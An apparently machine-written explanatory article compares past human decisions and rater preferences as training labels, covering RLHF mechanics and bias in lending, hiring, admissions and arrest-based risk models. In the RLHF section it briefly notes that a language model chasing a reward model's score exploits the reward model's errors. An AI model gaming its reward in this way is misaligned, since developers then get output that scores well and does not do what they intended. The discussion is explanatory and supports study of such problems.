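# Past human decisions and rater preferences as training labels

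## The two kinds of label and how each trains a model

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Models that screen loan applicants, job candidates or defendants often learn from labels that institutions produced in their ordinary work. Language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, learn partly from labels that people produce on request by choosing between two answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

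One kind of label is a past human decision, such as the "approved" a loan officer wrote in a bank's file listing an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and repayment history. The other is a rater's preference between two outputs. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two chatbot answers about the capital of France. Answer A is the single word "Paris". Answer B adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the person comparing them has marked B as better.

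A decision label, such as "approved" on a loan application, records what a person or institution decided. A preference label, such as a mark beside answer B, records which of two responses a rater chose. An outcome label records what happened after the decision, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. Loan files often include one, added years later. Outcome labels exist only for people whom the decision-maker selected, because an applicant who never got the loan had no chance to repay it. Statisticians call this situation selective labels.

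A bank that trains a model on its officers' past loan approvals usually wants to predict who will repay, not what the officers would have decided. Repayment is then the target, and the officer's approval is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a target nobody has measured. Researchers disagree about whether a rater's choice is also a proxy or is itself the target.

### What a model learns from past decisions

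A supervised model learns from labeled cases. For each loan file, it takes the entries about the applicant, called features, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares that number with the label, which is 1 for approved and 0 for declined, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

Suppose that 200 past applicants look identical on every recorded feature and that officers approved 150 of them. The model must give all 200 the same output, q. Under log loss, the usual measure of error, the average loss per applicant is −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75. So the model learns the average label for cases with those features. Real files rarely match exactly, so the model pools similar applicants, but it still estimates an average.

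The same 0.75 can arise in very different ways. Every officer may have wavered over these applicants, three officers in four may always have agreed to the loan while the fourth always refused, or the officers may have been reacting to something in the interview that nobody wrote down. Given enough files, averaging cancels random errors such as a misread figure. It does not remove label bias, which is a systematic difference between the label and the target. If officers routinely turned away good borrowers from one district, a model that predicts the officers' decisions accurately will turn them away too.

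The bank must also turn the prediction into an action. If it lends to everyone who scores above 0.5, all future applicants of this type get the loan, although the officers approved only three in four.

### RLHF in three steps

Training a model on preference labels takes more steps, because each label records which of two texts a rater preferred, while the developer wants a model that writes text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 tuned to do what users ask.

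1. *Initial fine-tuning.* About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This step is ordinary supervised learning.
2. *The reward model.* For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A separate model learned from these pairs to give any answer a score, with higher scores for the answers that contractors preferred.
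3. *Optimisation.* The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model toward answers with high scores.

The third step includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

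where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model from step one gave to it. If training has made an answer much more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is large and the answer needs a correspondingly higher score to be worth it. The constant β sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its score without restraint ends up exploiting the errors. They also mixed in some further training on ordinary text, since the tuning had lowered performance on several public tests.

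The two uses of human judgment differ most in how the labels train a model. A loan model learns from the labels directly and predicts them for whoever applies. In RLHF, the labels train a reward model, which is then used to train a language model. The language model generates its own outputs and shifts toward the kinds that score well. An error in a loan model affects the applicants it misjudges, but when a reward model scores some kind of output too highly, the language model learns to produce more of it.

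### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a statistical paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores, and a gap of zero means an even chance. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, then σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.75, so the gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

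Training finds the scores by minimising the same log loss as in the loan example, with a pair of answers in place of a loan file. The reward model is therefore also a supervised model that learns an average, in this case how often people choose A over B. A loan model built by logistic regression would give the 200 applicants above the same number, ln 3, before converting it to a probability of 0.75. Unlike a reward, though, the loan score has a fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero by convention, and shifted the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. A preference label doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the model can learn from a comparison even when every answer on offer is wrong.

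The formula also assumes that raters' preferences fit together in a particular way. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the gaps between scores add up to 2.20, and the formula then requires that they choose A over C 90% of the time. Real raters may choose differently. Lambert notes in his lecture that preferences over complicated things can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent such preferences.

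In practice, the 75% is rarely a count of votes on a single pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model had to infer the split from similar pairs. When several contractors did judge the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below that agreement rate.

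If training reached the exact maximum of the objective above, the model's odds of writing A instead of B would equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With a gap of ln 3 and β = 1, the odds triple. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000. Real training runs stop short of the exact maximum, but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards writing almost nothing but the preferred response, even when one rater in four did not share that preference. The bank's 0.5 cutoff similarly turned a split among the officers into a uniform decision.

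### From video clips to InstructGPT

Researchers have been teaching machines from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems with hand-built features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the incomparable pairs.

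Comparisons were attractive because people can recognise behaviour they can neither demonstrate nor write a formula for. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons. Raters received one or two sentences of instructions for each task and typically answered in three to five seconds, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, which capped the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

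*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces what followed. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with people choosing among four continuations of a text. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had people choose between two options instead, and focused on summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to nearly anything OpenAI's customers typed in. ChatGPT and Claude came next, both general chatbots that relied heavily on human-labelled data.

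The InstructGPT results supported the method. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented material, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But the rater's job was much harder than it had been five years earlier, when raters could see in two seconds whether a robot had landed on its feet. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question has to guess what the stranger wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong.

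### What developers combine with preference labels now

By 2026, human preference labels were one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers often check the answer against a known solution or run the code instead of using a rater. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can also use these checks to build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

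Developers increasingly use rubrics for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. A rubric lists explicit criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how another language model judges the response on each criterion and the results are combined into a single reward. This reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a checkable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer matches the correct one. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), covers an experiment in which using checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

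Rubrics have not made preference labels unnecessary, because somebody has to decide which criteria matter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference data to choose them. One model writes a rubric, a second applies it to two responses, and both earn reward when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer for long research reports on three signals: whether the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected, whether its format is valid, and how an AI judge rates it. Only the first signal rests directly on human comparisons of reports. In both designs, the raters' choices still influence the final model, but through one more step than in InstructGPT.

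Written principles can also guide the labeling. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a new constitution for its models, a long document that sets out the values it wants them to have and explains why. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings have the form of preference labels, but a model following the constitution takes the place of the human rater. Anthropic still engages crowd workers as well, and its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among their tasks.

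According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek first trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It fine-tunes each expert, then trains it by reinforcement learning with reward models suited to that area's criteria of success. A single model then learns from all the experts. Lambert reports that outsiders do not know how much of the feedback behind today's leading models comes from people and how much from other models. As of 2026, Lambert adds, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

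### The labels side by side

When a loan officer approved an application, the decision committed the bank's money, and the label "approved" records that decision. A preference label usually records a choice that had no effect beyond the model later trained on it.

A label made for training depends heavily on what the developer asked for. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same rating from the same person meant different things at the two stages. They also asked for answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. A bank's lending policy also shapes its officers' decisions, but the bank wrote it to guide lending, not to train a model.

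Some detail also disappears between the rater and the model. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they favoured one answer, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred. OpenAI's contractors also did not see the setting in which a customer would use the answer.

User ratings fall between decisions and paid comparisons. Chatbots commonly offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. These users asked their own questions, so they have a use for the answer, as a loan officer has a use for a good decision. But the buttons exist to collect feedback, and a careless click has almost no consequences for the user. Some companies train models on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. Anthropic (2026) states in its Transparency Hub that the training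 data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback from users.

| | Decision label | Preference label from a paid rater | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose when made | To run an institution | Usually to train or test a model | To react to an answer the user wanted; the company may train on it |
| Instructions given | Law, policy and local custom | From a sentence or two up to a detailed manual | Little beyond the wording of the button |
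| Stakes for the labeler | Responsibility for losses and complaints | Pay and further work; no personal use for the answer | Personal use for the answer; almost no cost for a careless click |
| What is recorded | The decision and the file behind it | Which response won, sometimes by how much | A thumb up or down, or a choice between two answers |
| What goes unrecorded | Impressions that never reached the file; what rejected people would have done | The original user's situation; often the rater's reasons; whether the better answer was good | The views of people who never click; usually the reason for the click |

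## Learning from past decisions in lending, hiring and justice

An institution automating its decisions can train a model on decision labels or outcome labels. Decision labels are easier to collect because every file contains one, even the files of people the staff turned away.

### Copying the decision

St George's Hospital Medical School in London began automating its admissions in the 1970s. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, analysed how colleagues chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to make the same choices, both to save work and to try to make selection more consistent. By 1979, after a series of adjustments, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

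The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities were then less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers reported this to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to the 1988 *BMJ* editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race.

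The editorial points out that the program had added no bias. It reproduced the panel's decisions, and the high correlation measured how closely it matched them. Comparing the program's results with the panel's gradings could not have exposed the discrimination, because those gradings contained it too. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial cites this as a reason to worry about the other schools.

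The best-known case from the machine-learning era is a recruiting tool that Amazon tried and abandoned. Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), said that a team had been working since 2014 on programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models had learned from patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* adds that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges.

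Besides being biased, Amazon's tool was returning results almost at random when the company shut it down, according to the Reuters report that Arab News ran in 2018. Press accounts also don't specify which label the models learned, such as past interviews or job offers. The case shows that a model can pick up an applicant's sex from the wording of a CV, but St George's is a clearer example of copying past decisions.

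In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. In its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state accused the company of training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement.

The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes two uses of human judgment. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights on the hypothesis that these would predict default, so their judgment shaped the model's design, not its labels. In 2019, Earnest began offering new student loans as well. The state alleges that the company designed the model for these loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier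 decisions on refinancing applicants, which would make those decisions its labels.

According to the state, the decisions were inconsistent. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the recommendation on both approval and price. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but didn't explain how to balance them. An underwriter could give someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the model's score supported, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. Earnest also had no set practice for recording exceptions, so anyone who later trained a model on these files would have struggled to tell an override from an ordinary approval.

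### What a cutoff does to a copied gap

A cutoff turns a split among officers into a uniform decision, and it can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose that applicants from the north and south of a city are equally likely to repay, but officers approved 80% of the northerners and 60% of the southerners. A model that can tell the groups apart, by postcode or by anything that reveals the postcode, learns scores of 0.8 for northerners and 0.6 for southerners. If the bank approves every score above 0.7, it accepts all the northerners and none of the southerners. The gap in approval rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100, even though the scores match the officers' approval rates exactly.

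The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.5, the bank would accept everyone and the gap would disappear. If the bank instead approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score, it would reproduce the old rates of 80% and 60%. Real applicants differ in income and debts, so their scores spread out and the jump is less extreme. But any single cutoff removes the inconsistency that used to let some southerners through. Under the old system, a southerner refused by one officer might have got the loan from another.

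### Outcomes that exist only for people who were selected

A bank can try to avoid copying past discrimination by training a model on repayment instead of approval, but it observes repayment only for the loans it made, a problem known as selective labels. Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained only on those loans can favor the group that the bank discriminated against.

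Their proof rests on three main assumptions, given here in their lending form:

- The bank observes repayment only for applicants whose loans it approved.
- The loan officer demands a higher expected repayment rate from one group, as if lending to that group carried an extra cost. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.
- The officer knows something that helps to predict repayment and that never enters the data, such as an impression from an interview.

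They also assume that the bank records repayment accurately for everyone who gets a loan, and that the model uses group membership and makes no correction for who was selected. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, X the recorded features, U the officer's unrecorded information, and R = 1 for the group that the officer disfavours. The officer lends when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

where c is the ordinary bar and τ is the size of the bias. Two theorems describe what happens as τ grows. A model trained to predict the decision gives the disfavoured group the same or lower scores, so it inherits the bias. A model trained to predict repayment among people who received loans gives that group the same or higher scores. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In both cases the scores of the other group stay where they were.

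The reversal can be proved by considering disfavoured applicants with identical files. The repayment rate among those who got loans equals the average for everyone with that file, plus whatever the officer gained by using private information to choose among them. If the officer sets a higher bar for approval, only applicants with more favourable private information get loans, so the repayment rate among borrowers rises.

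Suppose 1,000 southerners and 1,000 northerners have identical files. In each group, half are safe borrowers with a 10% risk of default and half are riskier, with a 30% risk, so each group would default at 20% overall. A loan officer can tell the two types apart in an interview, and lends to every northerner but only to the safe southerners. Of those who receive loans, 50 of the 500 southerners (10%) and 200 of the 1,000 northerners (20%) default. A model trained on these loans predicts that southerners are half as likely to default as northerners. A bank that used the model and lent only when predicted default was below 15% would accept every southerner and refuse every northerner.

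The same 2,000 files give quite different results when the bank chooses a different label:

| What the model learns to predict | Southerners | Northerners | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the officer | 50% | 100% | Northerners |
| Repayment, among borrowers only | 90% | 80% | Southerners |
| Repayment, with every refused applicant counted as a failure | 45% | 80% | Northerners |
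| Repayment if everyone had received a loan (unknown to the bank) | 80% | 80% | Neither |

The third row corresponds to another theorem. If the modeller fills in the missing outcomes with zeros, the bias passes into the model again, because each refusal is then recorded as a default.

Reversal does not make the model accurate. A bank that followed it and lent to all the southerners would see 20% of them default, twice the rate it expected. Rambachan and Roth note that the prediction error grows with the officer's bias and favours the group the officer treated badly. The same reasoning suggests that a group the officer had held to a lower standard would look worse in the data.

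The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without private information, the loan officer could not have picked out the safe southerners, and those who got loans would have defaulted at the same 20% rate as everyone else. If the law forbids the model to use group membership, the result depends on how well the other features predict it. Rambachan and Roth warn that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on noisier information about one group, may lead to different conclusions. They also leave out label bias in the outcome, which would arise in their main example, police searches, if officers fabricated evidence against some people and ignored it in others.

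They tested the theorems on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. Using one part of the searches, they estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from the full record, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the rest, they deleted the search results of people whose estimated chance fell below a cutoff, which they set lower for African Americans to imitate biased searching. They then trained new models on the remaining data, without the stated reasons. As they increased the bias, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population. Models trained on the search decision, or on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. Because the bias was artificial, the results confirm the mechanism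 but don't measure how New York's police behaved.

Counting missing outcomes as negative is common in medicine, where untested patients often enter the data as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women, leaving more cases undetected. Chang and Wiens train a model on tested patients, use it to estimate each untested patient's probability of illness, and retrain on the test results and estimates together. They also model who gets tested, which helps correct the estimates. In simulations and on partly simulated sepsis data, this method reduced the bias without lowering overall accuracy.

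Their method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same record are equally likely to be ill. Rambachan and Roth's reversal occurs only if that assumption is false and the decision-maker knows more than the record contains. The right correction depends on which situation applies, and that is hard to tell from the records alone.

### Why inconsistent recruiters can help

The southerners in the cutoff example lost out when the bank replaced its inconsistent officers with a consistent rule. Inconsistent past decisions can also be useful, because they produce evidence about people whom a consistently biased recruiter would never have interviewed. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, modeled this effect and ran a field experiment on hiring.

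In the theoretical model, a recruiter chooses between a conventional and an unconventional candidate for each interview. The recruiter is biased towards the conventional one but sometimes picks the unconventional one for reasons unrelated to quality, such as mood or the weather. An algorithm then learns how often each type gets a job offer, counting candidates who were never interviewed as failures.

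Suppose unconventional candidates pass 60% of their interviews and conventional ones pass 30%. If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate in 40 of 100 pairs, 24 unconventional and 18 conventional candidates receive offers. The algorithm ranks the unconventional type higher and always chooses it, which corrects the recruiter's mistake. If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate in only 20 pairs, 12 unconventional and 24 conventional candidates receive offers. The algorithm then always chooses the conventional type, and unconventional candidates go from a fifth of the interviews to none. With these pass rates, the algorithm helps only if the recruiter picks the better candidate more than a third of the time.

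Cowgill proves several general results along these lines. If the recruiter is biased and perfectly consistent, the algorithm copies the bias exactly and fits the historical data very well. If the biased recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the algorithm increases the bias. With enough inconsistency, the algorithm reduces the bias, but it eliminates it only if the recruiter was choosing at random. Less inconsistency is needed for a reduction when the candidates differ more in quality. An algorithm can improve most on people in settings where it fits their past decisions poorly, so an engineer who looks for a close fit, as at St George's, will tend to avoid those settings.

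Part of the problem in the example comes from counting uninterviewed candidates as failures. If the algorithm had learned only from interviews, its data would have shown pass rates of 60% and 30% in both cases. But this works because Cowgill assumes that the recruiter departs from habit at random. If the recruiter had interviewed only unconventional candidates who seemed exceptional in some way that the CV did not record, their pass rate would overstate the quality of the other unconventional candidates.

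The field experiment took place at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The training did not account for how recruiters had chosen whom to interview, so applicants without an interview again counted as failures. Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and estimated that some 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw with even odds then decided whether each of the 800 got an automatic interview or went through the recruiters' usual screening. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

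Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. Another 30% got interviews only because the algorithm approved them. Recruiters would have rejected these candidates, most often for a lack of qualifications, but 37% of them passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters approved, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, on rough measures such as lines of code added and deleted.

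The gains came mainly from unconventional candidates, who had no referral, had no previous job or came from less prestigious colleges. The gains were largest among applicants whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. But the experiment tested only people whom the algorithm had approved, so it could not measure how many good candidates both the algorithm and the recruiters had missed.

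These results are compatible with Rambachan and Roth's theorem that filling in missing outcomes with zeros passes on the bias, because a model can inherit some of the recruiters' bias and still be less biased than they are. Rambachan and Roth compare a model trained on more biased decisions with one trained on less biased decisions, while Cowgill compares the algorithm with the recruiters it replaces.

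### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

A company can also create useful variation on purpose by interviewing some applicants it is uncertain about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared this approach with ordinary supervised learning. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and one in ten interviews led to a hire.

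Li and colleagues trained their models on applicants who had been interviewed, to predict whether the company hired them. They considered two other labels: the recruiter's decision to interview, and a label that counted everyone without an interview as a failure. They rejected both because each confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. The initial data came from applications made in 2016 and 2017. The models then chose among the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, and learned from the results after every 100 applications.

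The supervised model interviewed the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is large when an applicant's combination of features is rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The supervised model ranks the first higher. The exploring model scores them at about 0.24 and 0.25, so it ranks the second higher. That applicant may turn out to be better than expected, and the interview will improve the next estimate either way.

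| Who chooses the interviews | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The version published in 2025 in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same figures. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did. The exploring model's gain in Black and Hispanic candidates came from a bonus for every kind of unfamiliar applicant, not from a diversity target. Its rate of hires per interview was about five percentage points lower than the supervised model's, but still well over twice the recruiters' rate.

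The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar files, which is reasonable only if recruiters had no useful information beyond those files. The recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised entries as the models. A check that used the random assignment of applicants to stricter and more lenient recruiters also found no sign that recruiters were selecting better people based on information missing from the data.

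This may explain why the supervised model did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants, although Rambachan and Roth's work might suggest that it would. The reversal they describe occurs only when decision-makers use private information, and these recruiters seem to have had very little. The label, whether the company hires someone after an interview, is an outcome of the recruiter's screening, but it is also a decision by the managers who vote on the candidate. Their judgment may be biased too, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Among the few employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the models' scores correlated more positively with later success than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

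### Arrest as a label

Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how long a sentence should be and who gets parole. The scores are usually meant to estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime. Nobody can observe all crimes, so developers train the models on whether police arrested the person again. That label depends on what the person did, whether anyone reported it, where the police looked and whom they chose to arrest. It is also selective, because a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has little chance of being rearrested.

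Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how often violent crimes known to the police led to an arrest. Their data covered about 3.5 million incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender recorded as Black or White. The arrest rate was about 73% for murder and 29% for rape. Within Tennessee, the rate for simple assault was 54% in and around Nashville but 26% in Memphis. If one person in each place committed a simple assault, the person in Nashville would be about twice as likely to be rearrested, and a model trained on rearrests could learn to treat that person as twice the risk.

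Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with White offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders. Location explains much of this gap. Within Memphis and within Nashville, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But arrests were rare in Memphis, where half of Tennessee's recorded assaults by Black offenders took place, compared with 5% of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may cooperate less. Other research finds that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Arrest labels may therefore understate one group's offending for assault and overstate it for drugs, and a single correction for race would not fix both.

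A label of this kind also changes which features a model should use. Adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the target. It can therefore be a mistake to give a model every available feature, as developers often do on the theory that useless information does no harm. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that this happens when, among people who are alike on the other features, the added feature goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse. Their proof covers models in which the added feature has a linear effect.

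Neighbourhood can be such a feature. Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offences in a heavily policed district and one in four elsewhere, and that one person from each area had two arrests last year. The person in the heavily policed district probably committed about four offences, and the other about eight. If the average is six in both places, and people tend to move halfway back towards it the following year, the first person can be expected to commit five offences and the second seven. On average, those would lead to 2.5 arrests for the first person and 1.75 for the second. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person but wrongly rate that person as more dangerous. Without neighbourhood, it would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

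Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models for predicting reoffending, using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The researchers had data on actual rearrests but had to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted reoffending better if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can't tell from the records which is true, and so has to decide on other grounds whether to include the neighbourhood. If arrests differed from offences only by random error, adding information would generally improve the predictions.

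### How today's decisions become tomorrow's labels

Once a model is in use, its decisions become training data for the next model. In the cutoff example, the bank's next training set would contain approvals for every northerner and for no southerner. A new model trained on those decisions would learn scores of 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. The officers' mixed decisions would no longer be in the data, so lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would no longer get southerners approved.

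Training on repayment can correct a lending model's mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals. When the model wrongly approves a group of applicants, their defaults appear in the next training set. A group it wrongly refuses has no loans that could reveal the error, so the overestimate of risk can persist for as long as the bank follows the model, however often the bank retrains it. Counting refused applicants as defaults is worse, because each refusal then becomes evidence for refusing similar applicants.

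Cowgill points out that a consistent algorithm also removes the accidental variation that made its own training data useful. A company that replaces all its recruiters with an algorithm may improve its hiring once and then stop learning, which matters most if the job or the applicants change. Deliberate exploration is more efficient than relying on human inconsistency, though some people consider partly random decisions unethical. The exploring algorithm in Li and colleagues' study avoids random selection by giving bonuses to the applicants it has the least data on. These bonuses shrink as results come in, so any lasting change in who gets interviews depends on how well the new candidates do.

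Their study could only approximate this process, because the models could learn about an applicant only if the company's recruiters had also chosen that person for an interview. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five results. It would therefore stay uncertain about theatre graduates for longer than a model in real use, and would keep selecting them to resolve the uncertainty. If the five were unusually good in ways their files did not show, the model would also overestimate the other 45.

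Exploration is much easier for a developer of language models than for a bank or a court. If a reward model was trained on few answers of a certain kind, the developer can generate some and pay raters to compare them. A bank can fill the gap in its data only by lending to people its current model predicts will default, and a court would have to release defendants its model classifies as dangerous.

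Better records can at least make the origin of each label clear. The 2025 settlement requires Earnest to keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, how the company used it, and whether the company approved the loan and at what price. For loans that applicants accepted, Earnest must also keep the history of late payments and defaults. With these records, whoever trains the next model can tell how much an earlier model influenced each decision.

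## Whose judgments the labels record

A bank's training data may contain the decisions of 50 loan officers, and a preference dataset may contain the choices of several thousand raters. A model trained on either dataset usually learns a single score for each case, and that score depends on who the people were and how much they disagreed.

### Recruiters who judge the same interviews

Differences between decision-makers are hard to measure from ordinary records. An officer who refuses many loans may be strict or may see weaker applicants. A fair comparison requires several people to judge the same cases, or an employer that assigns cases at random.

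In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (2022), Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues used 100 recorded job interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company that sells automated interview scoring and whose staff co-wrote the study. They recruited 926 Americans online, without requiring hiring experience, and 1,133 people in India who had worked in human resources. Each grader watched three randomly assigned interviews and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each candidate. The graders also answered standard questionnaires about their attitudes and how they make decisions.

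In both countries, graders gave higher scores if they trusted their feelings when making decisions, looked for the best option instead of settling for a good one, or considered their own culture superior. Other effects appeared in only one country. More patriotic Americans gave lower scores to the candidates, who were Indian. In India, graders who supported women's rights more strongly gave lower scores, but in the United States this made no significant difference.

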